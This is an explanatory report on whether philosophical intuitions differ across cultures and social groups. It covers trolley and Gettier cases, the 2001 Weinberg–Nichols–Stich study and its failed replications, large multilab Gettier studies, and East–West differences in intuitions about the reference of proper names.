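# Do moral and philosophical intuitions differ between cultures and social groups?

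## What are philosophical intuitions, and why does it matter who has them?

A philosophical intuition is a judgment about a real or imagined case, such as "she does not know" or "that is wrong", that a person makes without working through an explicit argument. Philosophers use these judgments as evidence. If a theory of knowledge implies that a character in a story knows something, and nearly everyone who hears the story thinks she does not, philosophers usually count that against the theory. This procedure, called the method of cases, is common in ethics, the theory of knowledge and the philosophy of language.

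For most of the twentieth century, philosophers relied largely on their own verdicts and those of the people around them, and seldom checked whether anyone else agreed. Since the early 2000s, researchers in a field called experimental philosophy have used the methods of psychology to check. Many look for demographic differences, meaning differences in verdicts that correlate with culture, language, gender, age or social class.

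### A runaway trolley

The best-known moral example comes from the British philosopher Philippa Foot, and Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) built a family of cases around it in *The Trolley Problem*. A trolley driver rounds a bend, sees five workmen on the track ahead, and finds that the brakes have failed. The driver can steer onto a side track, but one workman there cannot get clear in time. May the driver turn the trolley? "Everybody to whom I have put this hypothetical case says, Yes", Thomson writes, though she acknowledges in a footnote that one fellow philosopher might prefer to flip a coin.

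In another case, a surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs. A healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for a check-up, but he does not consent to being killed for his organs. Everybody Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not operate. Yet in both cases one person dies if the agent acts and five die if the agent does not, so something other than the number of deaths must explain why the verdicts differ.

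Foot's explanation was that killing one person is worse than letting five die. The surgeon has to choose between those two, so he must leave the young man alone. The driver is choosing between killing one and killing five, since he will run the five men down if he stays on course, and killing five is worse.

Thomson tested Foot's principle with a further case. The driver has fainted, and a passer-by is standing next to a switch that would send the trolley onto the side track. If he does nothing, he lets five men die but kills nobody, whereas if he throws the switch, he kills one. Foot's principle therefore implies that he must not throw it. Thomson judges that he may, and if she is right, the principle is false.

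The argument is valid, so its success depends on whether the verdict is right. Thomson reports that everyone agreed with her about the driver and the surgeon, but for the bystander, the case she uses to refute Foot's solution, she reports "my own feeling". According to *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, a later article on her work, she eventually no longer thought she had been right to reject that solution.

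In another of Thomson's cases, now as famous as the first, someone is standing on a footbridge above the track next to a very large man. If he were shoved in front of the trolley, his body would stop it before it reached the five. Everybody she asked said that the shove would be wrong. Thomson doubted that this was because it uses a person as a mere means, although that explanation would also cover the surgeon. In a further case, the side track loops back towards the five, and only the body of the man on it can stop the trolley. The agent needs that man just as the surgeon needs the donor, but she still thought it permissible to turn the trolley. Some people felt more uneasy about the loop than about the plain switch. She did not treat every reaction as final, and she set this one aside because she thought an extra bit of track could hardly make a major moral difference. She proposed that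 one may redirect an existing threat from five people to one if the means, such as turning a trolley, do not themselves violate the one person's rights, as shoving him would.

Psychologists and philosophers call stories like this, in which harming one person would save several others, sacrificial dilemmas. They are deliberately odd. *Experimental Philosophy Within its Proper Bounds* (Symons, 2019) describes how students first hearing the trolley problem sensibly suggest shouting a warning or jamming the mechanism, and the teacher has to rewrite the story until no such option remains. This isolates the moral question, but it also takes people far from the situations in which they normally judge well, which Symons thinks is a weakness of the method.

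### A true belief that is not knowledge

The classic non-moral example is only three pages long. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, took aim at a definition that several philosophers had proposed in one form or another. It holds that a person S knows a proposition P if, and only if:

1. P is true,
2. S believes that P, and
3. S is justified in believing that P.

Gettier's argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false, since good evidence sometimes misleads. The second is that if a person is justified in believing one thing and correctly deduces another from it, they are also justified in believing the other.

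Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and, without knowing it, he also has ten coins in his pocket. So his conclusion meets all three conditions, since it is true, he believes it, and he has good grounds for it. But Gettier writes that it is "equally clear" that Smith does not know it, because the coins in his own pocket make the belief true, while he based it on the coins in Jones's.

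In a second story with the same structure, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones turns out to be driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

Philosophers call any story in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck a Gettier case. The philosopher Edouard Machery, in a post on his book *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, separates the "target content" of a case, which bears on the philosophical issue, from its "superficial content", which does not. In Gettier's own stories, the coins, Fords and Barcelona are superficial content, while the lucky match between a justified belief and the truth is the target content. Machery also dislikes the word "intuition", because he thinks people judge these stories just as they judge what they read in a newspaper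 or a novel. Whatever these judgments are called, researchers can still compare them across groups.

### Who are "we"?

Both arguments depend on readers accepting the verdict. A philosopher who writes that "we" would not say that Smith knows is making a factual claim about other people, and the usual evidence for such claims was thin. Frank Jackson, who defends the method of cases, accepts that it is an empirical question what intuitions people have. But Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), in *Experimental Philosophy*, note that Jackson thought it generally enough for philosophers to consult their own intuitions or try the case out on their students. A show of hands in a lecture room is a poor way to measure intuitions, because students can see one another's answers and may guess what the lecturer hopes to hear, and the lecturer may remember the count as more lopsided than it was.

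The profession was also selective. Symons recalls that a small number of prominent departments, mostly in elite universities, shaped post-war philosophy in North America and the United Kingdom. Philosophers there sometimes said that a person who failed to see a case the right way had a "tin ear". If a discipline treats dissent about cases as a lack of talent, its members will tend to agree, and their agreement is weak evidence of what other people think.

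Surveying ordinary people does not fully solve this problem, because most participants in psychological research come from a small part of humanity that psychologists call WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. Suppose nine in ten American undergraduates say that Smith does not know. Nearly everyone on earth might agree, or perhaps only English speakers or people with a certain schooling would. Surveying ten thousand more undergraduates from the same universities could not settle which, so researchers could collect a lot of data without testing the assumption about "us".

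Experimental philosophers began to test it by turning the cases into questionnaires. Participants read a vignette, a short story such as Gettier's, and then answer a question about it. In 2001 a team published the first comparison of this kind between cultures. Sytsma and colleagues explain a limit of this design. When researchers randomly assign participants to read about either a switch or a footbridge, any difference in the answers beyond what chance would produce comes from the stories. But researchers cannot randomly assign people to grow up in Seoul or Chicago, so the two groups may differ in age, income or education as well as in culture, and any of these could explain a difference in their answers.

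Researchers disagree about which differences between people count as demographic. Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, include personality traits and styles of thinking, because a critic of intuitions could appeal to those differences too. Others keep the term for groupings such as nationality, gender and age.

### Three ways for two groups to compare

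"The groups differed" can describe quite different situations. The invented percentages below show the share of each group who call an act permissible.

| Kind of result | Act | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level difference | Diverting the trolley | 85% | 65% |
| Reversal | Diverting the trolley | 70% | 30% |
| Shared pattern | Diverting the trolley | 85% | 65% |
| | Pushing the man | 30% | 20% |

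In a level difference, most people in both groups give the same verdict, but the majority is larger in one group. A philosopher could use that verdict against Foot's principle in either group. In a reversal, the two majorities give opposite verdicts, so the same argument would start from a premise that most of Group B rejects.

Two groups share a pattern when their judgments shift in the same direction as the story changes. Here both groups approve much less of pushing than of diverting. Approval drops by 55 points in Group A and 45 in Group B, from different starting levels. This shared drop is the important fact for Thomson's puzzle, because she wanted to explain the contrast between cases.

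One set of data can show more than one of these. The last two rows show both a level difference and a shared pattern. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other had approved of diverting, and 25% and 10% had approved of pushing, there would have been a reversal on the first case but still a shared pattern across the two. Knobe similarly notes in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups* that a single experiment can show both that children's answers differ from adults' and that children follow the adult pattern to a surprising degree. Much of the disagreement over whether intuitions vary arises because people make different comparisons using the same figures.

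The labels also don't measure the size of a gap. A difference of 52% against 48% is technically a reversal, even though it is trivial, while the much larger difference of 95% against 55% is only a level difference.

### Significance, size and replication

Researchers question a sample to draw conclusions about a population, so they must ask whether a difference between groups could be due to chance in who took part. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if one at least that large would turn up by chance less than 5% of the time if the two populations were alike.

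Effect size is how large a difference or association is, which is separate from whether it is statistically significant. If 52% of one group of 5,000 people and 49% of another say that Smith knows, the difference is significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about three times in a thousand. But hardly anyone would notice it in conversation. If 14 people in one group of 20 and 9 in another say that Smith knows, the gap is 25 points but is not significant. This doesn't show that the groups agree, because the study is too small to rule out a real difference.

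Stich and Machery compiled a long list of studies reporting demographic differences in intuitions, but left out effect sizes because the original papers had not always calculated them. Counting the studies on such a list can show how widely researchers have found differences, but not how large those differences are.

Some significant results are also flukes due to chance. A team that makes twenty comparisons where no real difference exists can expect about one to pass the usual threshold for significance. Researchers can check for flukes through replication, which means repeating a study to see whether its result recurs. In a direct replication they use the same materials and procedure, often with many more participants. In a conceptual replication they test the same idea with different materials, for instance by replacing Gettier's coins with a different lucky coincidence. If the result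 doesn't recur in a large direct replication, it was probably a fluke. A failed conceptual replication is harder to interpret, because the new story may have caused the failure. Studies in a new language fall between the two, since even a careful translation changes the materials a little.

Sytsma and colleagues acknowledge that some early work in experimental philosophy fell short of today's standards for sample size and statistical reporting. Many researchers now preregister their studies, recording their predictions and design in advance so that they cannot quietly pick whichever comparison happened to succeed.

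This report asks how much intuitions vary, between which groups and on which cases, and what follows for philosophy if they do. Knobe, in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences*, observes that nobody thought intuition was infallible, so the worry has to be that it goes wrong much more often than philosophers had supposed. Some experimental philosophers have argued that variation between groups is evidence that it does. An answer to the first question does not settle the second. Level differences on a hundred cases might leave every majority verdict, and every theory built on one, unchanged. But a single reversal on the bystander at the switch would be awkward for Thomson's case against Foot's principle, which rests on that verdict.

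## Do people in different cultures judge knowledge differently?

The first study to compare philosophical intuitions across cultures was about knowledge. For *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2001), Weinberg, Nichols and Stich gave short questionnaires to undergraduates at Rutgers University in New Jersey, mostly in introductory classes and large lectures. The participants they called "Western" were Americans of European ancestry. The East Asian participants were Chinese, Japanese or Korean, and included immigrants and the children of immigrants.

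Earlier research gave a reason to expect a difference between cultures. The psychologist Richard Nisbett and his colleagues had reported that East Asians tend to classify things by overall similarity, while Westerners pay more attention to causes. A Gettier case closely resembles an ordinary case of knowledge, except that the belief comes to be true in an odd way. People who go by similarity might therefore be more likely to call it knowledge.

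The team tested this with a story about a car. Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so Bob thinks she drives an American car. He hasn't heard that the Buick was recently stolen, or that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Bob's belief about her car is therefore still true, and the students had to choose whether he "really knows" it or "only believes" it.

About three quarters of the Western students chose "only believes", the answer most philosophers would give. Most of the East Asian students chose "really knows". The team had also collected answers from students with family roots in India, Pakistan or Bangladesh, but had set them aside because it had no prediction for that group. When the team went back to these answers, it found an even larger gap with the Western students.

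The Western and South Asian students also judged two other stories differently. In one, Mike points at a zebra in a zoo and correctly calls it a zebra, but the zoo could have painted a mule to look like a zebra so well that he would not have noticed. In the other, Jim believes on good evidence that nicotine alone does not cause cancer. Tobacco companies could have faked the evidence but did not.

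The team then presented the nicotine story and a slightly different zebra story to adults on the streets of New Brunswick, New Jersey, offering them McDonald's gift certificates for taking part. They used education as a stand-in for social class, comparing people who had been to college with people who had not.

| Story | Group | Chose "really knows" |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Western students | 17 of 66 (26%) |
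| | East Asian students | 13 of 23 (57%) |
| | South Asian students | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Zebra | Western students | 19 of 62 (31%) |
| | South Asian students | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| | Adults with some college | 4 of 34 (12%) |
| | Adults without college | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| Nicotine | Western students | 7 of 66 (11%) |
| | South Asian students | 7 of 23 (30%) |
| | Adults with some college | 6 of 35 (17%) |
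| | Adults without college | 12 of 24 (50%) |

Only the car story produced a reversal. In the other stories, the groups differed only in degree. In one of these, a falling rock rewires a man's brain so that his estimates of the temperature are always right, though he has no idea of this. Asked whether he knows that it is 71 degrees, 32% of Western students and 12% of East Asian students said yes. The team suspected that East Asians cared more about whether a community supported the belief. In one new version, scientists sent by the community's elders did the rewiring, and in another, a meteor changed everybody on an island in the same way. Neither version produced a significant difference between the groups, though only ten Western students read the island version.

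Weinberg and his colleagues called the results preliminary, but argued that philosophers who appeal to "our" intuitions about knowledge may be describing only the habits of their own culture and class. They also allowed that some judgments might be universal. Hardly anyone in any group thought that a man who correctly predicts a coin toss from a "special feeling" knows how the coin will land.

### How strong was the first evidence?

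Thirteen of the 23 East Asian students (57%) said that Bob knows, so the reversal would have disappeared if two of them had answered differently. With a sample this small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 75%.

The p-values in the paper's appendix, which are used to judge whether a difference is significant, are also too small. They give the probability of exactly the observed split and leave out more extreme ones. The correction hardly matters for the car story, where a standard two-sided test on the same counts gives about 0.01 for Western against East Asian students. But for the zebra story, the p-value rises from just under 0.05 to about 0.13 for Western against South Asian students, and from 0.04 to nearly 0.06 for social class, so neither difference is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

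So the study could not settle the matter. For more than a decade, philosophers argued about what the results implied, but nobody published a repeat of the experiment.

### Repeating the car story

Nagel, San Juan and Mar (2013), in *Lay Denial of Knowledge for Justified True Beliefs*, put the car story at the end of a longer survey of 208 Canadian undergraduates. They used the original wording of the story but changed the question. Participants first answered that Bob knows, that he does not know, or that it was unclear from the story. Those who answered that he knows then had to choose between saying that he knows and saying that he feels as if he knows but doesn't actually know.

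At first, 57% of white students, 52% of East Asians and 60% of South Asians said that Bob knows. The second question reduced these shares to 32%, 29% and 43%, so most students in each group no longer held that he knows. Ethnicity made little difference at either stage, and the differences between ethnic groups in the final answers were not significant.

That effect of wording makes it hard to say what "most people" think about Bob. The psychologists Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman objected that Nagel's method of questioning pushed participants towards denying knowledge. They may be right, but if it pushed every group about equally, it would not explain why the groups gave such similar answers.

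A better reason for caution is that only 21 East Asian students answered the car question, fewer than in the original study, so a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Nagel and her colleagues also point out that some of their minority participants were probably the children or grandchildren of immigrants, who might have grown closer to the majority culture. But the original team had recruited people with similar backgrounds, so this cannot easily explain why only one study found a large gap.

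Two years later, Kim and Yuan used the story again with the original choice between "really knows" and "only believes", and found no evidence of a cultural difference (*No Cross-Cultural Differences in Gettier Car Case Intuition*, 2015). Working separately, Hamid Seyedsayamdost collected four sets of data, two online and two in person, and looked at social class as well as ethnicity. He could not reproduce the differences either. Three separate teams had now failed to reproduce the car result, with the old question and with a new one, and the most likely explanation is that the reversal was a fluke.

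### Other countries, other languages

Most of this work compared ethnic groups answering in English. People who have spent years in North American schools might share a way of talking about knowledge that people elsewhere do not.

Edouard Machery therefore led a study of participants in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan. His co-authors included Stephen Stich, who had helped to report the original differences. In all four countries, participants given two Gettier cases tended to deny that the character had knowledge. In *Gettier Across Cultures* (2015), Machery and his colleagues suggested that this judgment might reflect an innate and universal "core folk epistemology", a set of basic assumptions about knowledge that all humans share.

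Their evidence shows only that people in four quite different cultures do not count some justified true beliefs as knowledge, at least when researchers ask in certain ways. This is enough to challenge the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. It does not show that the four groups agree about every Gettier case, or that the judgment is innate.

The team then made a much wider comparison, reported in *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia* (2017), covering 24 sites in 23 countries (counting Hong Kong separately) and 17 languages. In *Cross-cultural Convergence of Knowledge Attribution in East Asia and the US*, Kim and Yuan summarise the two projects as showing that people from a wide range of countries, answering in their own languages, share the Gettier verdict.

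Both projects had a weakness in how they measured the effect of luck. To test whether luck makes people less willing to say that someone knows something, researchers need to compare the Gettier case with a closely matched ordinary case. Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, complain that most of the earlier cross-cultural work did not match the two closely, and sometimes used different plots and characters. Differences in people's answers to the two cases might therefore have come from something in the stories other than luck.

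### A squirrel, a barn and a diamond

Hall and his colleagues started from an experiment that had cast doubt on the Gettier verdict. In 2015 John Turri and two co-authors wrote three versions of a story that differ by only a few words. In each, an ecologist named Darrel is trying to identify a ground squirrel. In the ordinary version he sees one and identifies it correctly. In the Gettier version he is also right, but he is lucky, because almost all the animals around him belong to a nearly identical species. In the third version he picks the wrong species.

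Turri's team found no significant difference between the ordinary version and the lucky one and concluded that a danger that comes to nothing does not stop people from attributing knowledge. But they had only 135 participants across three versions, and Turri later told the replication team that this might have been too few to detect a difference.

In the far larger replication, student-led teams collected answers in 19 countries and territories between 2019 and 2021. The main result comes from 4,724 people. Besides the story about Darrel's squirrel, the teams used one about Gerald, who happens to look at a real building among convincing fakes, and one about Emma, who happens to choose a real diamond in a shop where many of the stones are fake. Each participant read all three stories, each in a different version.

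| Story | Ordinary case | True by luck | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darrel's squirrel | 71% | 60% | 23% |
| Gerald's building | 63% | 50% | 20% |
| Emma's diamond | 35% | 18% | 10% |

The percentages are the shares of answers that attributed knowledge. Luck lowered this share in every story, and from 57% to 43% across all three. Hall and his colleagues describe people as 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in the ordinary cases. That figure is a ratio of odds, so it does not mean that nearly twice as many people said "knows".

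The result for Darrel is close to what Turri's team had found. Their data gave an odds ratio of 2.00, with a plausible range from 0.77 to 5.21, which includes 1, or no effect. The new evidence overturns their conclusion but is largely consistent with their measurement. Luck did have an effect, but they had too few participants to distinguish it from chance.

These results only partly support Gettier. When Darrel was right by luck, 60% of answers still credited him with knowledge, and in the ordinary cases, where nothing about the belief was unusual, 43% of answers denied knowledge. The data show that people tend to attribute knowledge less often when luck is involved, not that they generally agree that a lucky true belief isn't knowledge. The luck cases are also "counterfeit-object" cases, in which the character looks at the genuine thing but is surrounded by fakes, whereas Gettier's own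 characters reasoned from a false belief. Nagel's team found that people were less willing to attribute knowledge when the character had formed a false belief.

### The story mattered more than the place

Across all three versions, people attributed knowledge to Darrel in an average of 52% of answers and to Emma in 21%. The stories have the same structure, so some other difference between them must explain the gap. That difference may be expertise, since Darrel is a professional ecologist, whereas Emma cannot tell a diamond from an imitation in any version of her story. Some of the collaborators tested this with another story in which they varied the character's expertise, and participants attributed knowledge more often to the experts.

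By contrast, Hall and his colleagues' statistical model put the variation between data-collection sites at close to zero. This is some evidence that intuitions about knowledge are shared across cultures, but it is weaker than the number of countries suggests.

For one thing, that part of the model measured whether people at some sites were generally more inclined to say "knows", not whether luck made a bigger difference in one place than in another. Two sites could have the same average even if people at one distinguished sharply between the ordinary and lucky cases and people at the other hardly did.

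The range of cultures was also narrower than 19 regions might suggest. Almost a third of the participants were in the United States, and 70% of all participants described themselves as white. Taiwan and Singapore together supplied 141 people, about 3% of the total, and there were no sites in South Asia, Africa or Latin America. Most participants were students. The analysis excluded nearly half of those who completed the survey, mainly for getting at least one of the three comprehension questions wrong. Hall and his colleagues found similar results with looser exclusion rules, but their findings still apply mainly to educated young people who can follow this kind of story.

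The largest replication therefore adds little evidence on the comparison that began the debate, between Western and East or South Asian people. Better evidence comes from the repeated failure to reproduce the car result and from the Machery-led studies, which tested people in their own languages.

Kim and Yuan's later work partly fills this gap by testing for a pattern that nobody would expect on general grounds. According to Knobe, Wesley Buckwalter had found that Western participants judge beliefs that are true by luck differently when the outcome is bad. For example, a mayor signs a contract that he believes will help people, but somebody has secretly swapped it for another that happens to help them too. People tend to say that the mayor did not know he would help them. If both contracts harm people instead, they tend to say that he did know he would harm them. Kim and Yuan translated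 the materials into Chinese and Korean and found the same asymmetry in China and South Korea, even when they asked what an onlooker knew. It is hard to attribute such a peculiar shared pattern to chance or to politeness towards the researcher.

### What remains

The best-supported cultural differences concern doubt rather than luck. People ordinarily say that someone who glances at a working clock knows the time. They become less willing to say so if the story mentions that clocks sometimes stop and that the person has not checked this one, even though the clock is fine. Philosophers call this sceptical pressure. In Nagel's Canadian survey, it reduced the share of answers that firmly attributed knowledge from 75% to 42%, and the team found no sign that the effect depended on ethnicity.

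John Waterman and colleagues (2018) compared people in different countries and concluded that raising an unrealised possibility of error can influence judgments about knowledge across cultures, but not equally in all of them. On their view, people in different cultures draw on the same considerations but weigh them differently. The Canadian result does not refute this, since all of Nagel's participants were studying in the same country.

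The zebra story works the same way, because the mule is only a possibility. Krzysztof Sękowski, Adrian Ziółkowski and Maciej Tarnowski repeated it with a considerably larger sample than the original and again found that Indian participants were more likely than Western ones to say that the visitor knows. It is odd that this result has held up when the original difference was not significant on a proper test, while the car result, which looked much stronger in 2001, has not.

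The social-class result has a worse replication record. Seyedsayamdost did not find it, and in the multilab study each extra year of education lowered knowledge attributions only very slightly, and the effect depended on how the team set up the analysis. However, a sample of mostly students is a poor test of class, so the evidence against a class difference is weaker than the evidence against the cultural reversal.

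People in different cultures respond to luck in a similar pattern, but they probably differ in how strongly they respond to doubt. That difference still matters for some arguments. When the American philosopher Fred Dretske introduced the zebra example in 1970, he wrote that most of us would hardly hesitate to say that the visitor knows he is looking at zebras, and he mentioned the mules only afterward. In the 2001 study, students read about the mules before answering. Half of the South Asian students agreed that the visitor knows, but more than two thirds of the Western students disagreed.

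## Do East Asians and Westerners disagree about what a name refers to?

A related finding has held up better than the car story. In 2004 Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, who had both worked on the car study, joined Edouard Machery and Ron Mallon to compare American and Chinese students' intuitions about proper names. The two groups tended to disagree about whom a name refers to, and most later teams have also found a difference. It is less clear that the disagreement is really about names.

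Philosophers have two main accounts of what determines who a name refers to. According to descriptivism, which goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, speakers associate a description with each name, and the name refers to whoever fits that description uniquely or best. If nobody fits, it refers to nobody. The American philosopher Saul Kripke proposed a causal-historical account, in which somebody first gives the name to a person and it then passes along a chain of speakers. The name keeps referring to that person as long as the chain leads back to them, even if everything people now believe about them is false.

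The two accounts usually give the same answer, so Kripke invented a case in which they differ. Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose a man called Schmidt actually did the work, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. Descriptivism implies that when these people say "Gödel" they are talking about Schmidt, though they have never heard of him, because their description fits him. On the causal-historical account they are talking about Gödel, because the chain leads back to him.

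Kripke thought it obvious that they are not talking about Schmidt. Almost all philosophers agreed, including most of his opponents, and traditional descriptivism never regained its support. The case has a real parallel. Most people who have heard of Giuseppe Peano know him only as the inventor of the standard axioms of arithmetic, but Richard Dedekind invented them first, as van Dongen, Colombo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Intuitions About the Reference of Proper Names*.

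### Rutgers and Hong Kong

Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004), in *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style*, based their prediction on the same psychological research as the car study. If Westerners pay more attention to causes than East Asians do, they should be more inclined to trace a name back along a causal chain. The team gave four vignettes, all in English, to 31 Western students at Rutgers and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong.

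One vignette closely followed Kripke. John has learned in college that Gödel proved the theorem and knows nothing else about him. Participants were asked whether John, when he uses the name, is talking about "the person who really discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic" or the person who stole the manuscript. Another vignette had the same structure but concerned the Chinese astronomer Tsu Ch'ung Chih. Participants scored a point each time they chose the thief, the causal-historical answer. The Western students averaged 1.13 out of 2 and the Chinese students 0.63. Li (2021), in *The Origin of Cross-Cultural Differences in Referential Intuitions*, reports that 58% of the Western students and 29% of the Chinese students chose the thief in the Gödel vignette.

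That is a reversal, but the Western majority was only 18 of 31 people. Van Dongen and colleagues also criticise the original team for adding up yes-or-no answers and using a test meant for continuous measurements to compare the averages. This matters little for the main result, because the original team also analysed the two vignettes separately with a more suitable test, and both differences were significant.

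The other two vignettes followed Kripke's Jonah case, in which a legend grows around a real person until no true detail is left. Descriptivism implies that the name then refers to nobody. The two groups hardly differed, with Western students averaging 1.23 and Chinese students 1.32. The team suggested the vignettes may have been too long, or that both groups thought it uncharitable to say that a speaker was talking about no one.

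### Does the difference recur?

Barry Lam suspected that the Hong Kong students had answered differently because they were reading in a second language. He wrote a new vignette in Cantonese about people whose only belief about Shakespeare is that he wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. In the story, someone called Spencer wrote it. Cantonese speakers mostly said, as Kripke would, that these people were talking about Shakespeare.

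In *Semantic intuitions*, Machery, Deutsch and colleagues (2010) varied the language and the story separately. They gave the original Gödel vignette in Chinese to 71 Hong Kong students, and 39% chose the causal-historical answer, compared with 62% of 82 Americans who read it in English. They then gave Lam's vignette in English to 19 students in Hong Kong, and 18 chose Shakespeare. The difference therefore came from the story rather than the language.

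The team argued that Lam's vignette was a poor test. It mentions "a group of people" who know little about Shakespeare, which suggests that other speakers know more, and its answer options use the names themselves, which may lead readers to choose "Shakespeare". Both points are reasonable, but if changes like these can raise the share of causal-historical answers in Hong Kong from 39% to 95%, the Gödel result cannot show that Chinese speakers are descriptivists about names in general.

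Li, Liu and colleagues, in *What is in a name?*, also found the difference between American and Chinese seven-year-olds. They told the children about a race that a dog called Max wins before running off to the North Pole. The announcer mistakenly names Pickles, who came second, as the winner, and this is all that anyone later learns about Pickles. A girl called Emily then says that Pickles won the race. She is right if "Pickles" refers to whichever dog fits her description, which is Max, but wrong if it refers to the dog who was given that name.

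Across two such stories, American children said Emily was wrong in 60% of their answers, and Chinese children in 37%. Among adults the figures were 65% and 48%. Because the gap also appears in children, formal training in science or philosophy cannot be its cause. A simple reluctance to contradict people cannot explain it either, because Chinese adults rejected 99% of the plainly false statements.

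FORRT's replication atlas entry *Semantics, cross-cultural style* lists one failed replication, from a large project led by Florian Cova, and one mixed result. Van Dongen and his colleagues ran the failed replication with Dutch and Hong Kong participants. They then statistically combined its results with the other available evidence in a meta-analysis of 13 studies and 4,691 people.

| Vignettes | Westerners | East Asians | Ratio between groups | Likely ratio in a new study |
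|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel cases, original design | 55% | 36% | 1.36 | 1.03 to 1.80 |
| All cases and designs | 58% | 50% | 1.18 | 0.96 to 1.44 |

The percentages are the share of answers that were causal-historical. The ratios come only from vignettes that researchers gave to both groups, so they do not exactly match the percentages. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.20 to 1.54, so the average difference on the Gödel case is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that the two groups lean in opposite directions is much weaker. East Asians lean towards Schmidt, but the interval for Westerners runs from 50% to 59%, so they may be evenly split. In the non-Gödel vignettes, most of them Jonah cases, van Dongen and colleagues found no clear cultural difference.

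The results also vary widely between vignettes. In the meta-analysis, across all designs, more than 80% of the variation in each group's results was due to real differences between vignettes and studies rather than chance in who took part. A new study of Westerners could plausibly find anything from 35% to 77% giving Kripke's answer, and one of East Asians anything from 19% to 80%. A failed replication is therefore unsurprising even if the average difference is real. Differences in design explained some of the variation, but no single feature explained it consistently. The underlying studies also had some basic weaknesses. For example, none had clearly matched its two cultural groups for age and sex.

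### Whom is John "talking about"?

Suppose you mistake Anna for her twin sister Beth and say, "Beth looks tired." The name "Beth" refers to Beth, but in a sense you are talking about Anna. Philosophers call the person the speaker has in mind (Anna) the speaker's reference, and the person the name picks out (Beth) the semantic reference. Kripke's argument concerns semantic reference, but several philosophers, including Kirk Ludwig, Max Deutsch and Richard Heck, have objected that the question "Whom is John talking about?" could be about either. A participant might choose Schmidt because John wants to talk about whoever proved the theorem, while still agreeing that the name "Gödel" refers to Gödel.

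Machery and others reworded the question to remove this ambiguity, and the cultural difference remained. Heck replied that the reworded question was still ambiguous. The ambiguity could explain the difference only if the two groups tended to read the question differently. The original study doesn't rule that out, as Machery's team said in 2004.

Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood noticed that the question is also ambiguous about whose point of view to take. John believes that Gödel discovered the theorem, so a participant who takes John's point of view might pick "the person who really discovered" it as John's way of describing Gödel. That would count as a descriptivist answer, even though the participant agrees with Kripke.

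They tested this on Americans in 2011. According to Li, 39% gave the causal-historical answer to the original question. The share fell to 22% when they asked whom John *thinks* he is talking about, and rose to about 74% when they spelled out what John does not know. Rewording the question changed the share by about 50 points, far more than the average gap between cultures.

Sytsma, Livengood and colleagues (2014), in *Reference in the Land of the Rising Sun*, asked the same questions in Japan. Li reports that Americans again shifted with the wording, from 31% to 69%, while Japanese participants stayed between 30% and 40%, so clarifying the question did not close the gap. Beebe and Undercoffer (2016), in *Individual and Cross-Cultural Differences in Semantic Intuitions*, also found a robust cultural difference after controlling for point of view and the order in which participants learn the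 facts.

The Japanese result may depend on grammar. Japanese and Chinese have no equivalent of "the", and Izumi, Kasaki and colleagues (2018) argue in *Definite Descriptions and the Alleged East-West Variation* that this made the translated answer options ambiguous. They ran two experiments that controlled for the problem and concluded that Japanese speakers' judgments may not differ from English speakers'.

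Li tried to control the point of view more thoroughly. In one of the new stories, a shy strongman called Basil secretly builds a hospital overnight and leaves town. The mayor finds Flint inside and gives him the credit. Emily, who has learned nothing else about him, says that Flint built the hospital. Some participants judged whether she was right. Others judged whether her teacher, who is just as misinformed, would give her extra credit. A third group judged the same statement from Kermit, a puppet who has read the whole story.

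| Question | Americans answering "no" | Chinese answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Is Emily right? | 90% | 32% |
| Will the teacher give her credit? | 33% | 23% |
| Is Kermit right? | 95% | 85% |

The gap between American and Chinese participants shrank from 58 points to 10 when the question specified whose knowledge counted. When it did not, most Americans answered from their own position and most Chinese participants from Emily's. One participant wrote, "From Emily's perspective, she is right." The minority of Americans who sided with Emily gave similar reasons. This fits earlier psychological research on how people follow instructions from a partner who cannot see everything they can. Wu, Barr and colleagues (2013), in *How culture influences perspective taking*, found that Chinese and Western participants were both distracted by things only they could see, but that the Chinese participants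 were better at suppressing the distraction.

The experiment does not show that the two groups share Kripke's intuition. The philosopher Nicolò D'Agruma objects that both theories of names predict the same answers about the teacher and about Kermit. Agreement on those questions shows that people can follow a point of view, but does not show which theory they favour. Michael Devitt offers a rival explanation, that Chinese participants call Emily right because she could not have known better. Li (2023), in *Cross-cultural variation and perspectivalism*, replies that nobody can judge Emily blameless without considering what she knows, so the two explanations are nearly the same.

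On either explanation, someone can say that Emily is right without thinking that "Flint" refers to Basil, which is a serious problem for the usual interpretation of the cultural difference. Li suggests that people may fix a name's reference in either way, depending on whose point of view they take, and does not conclude that the answers are irrelevant to reference.

### Judging names and using them

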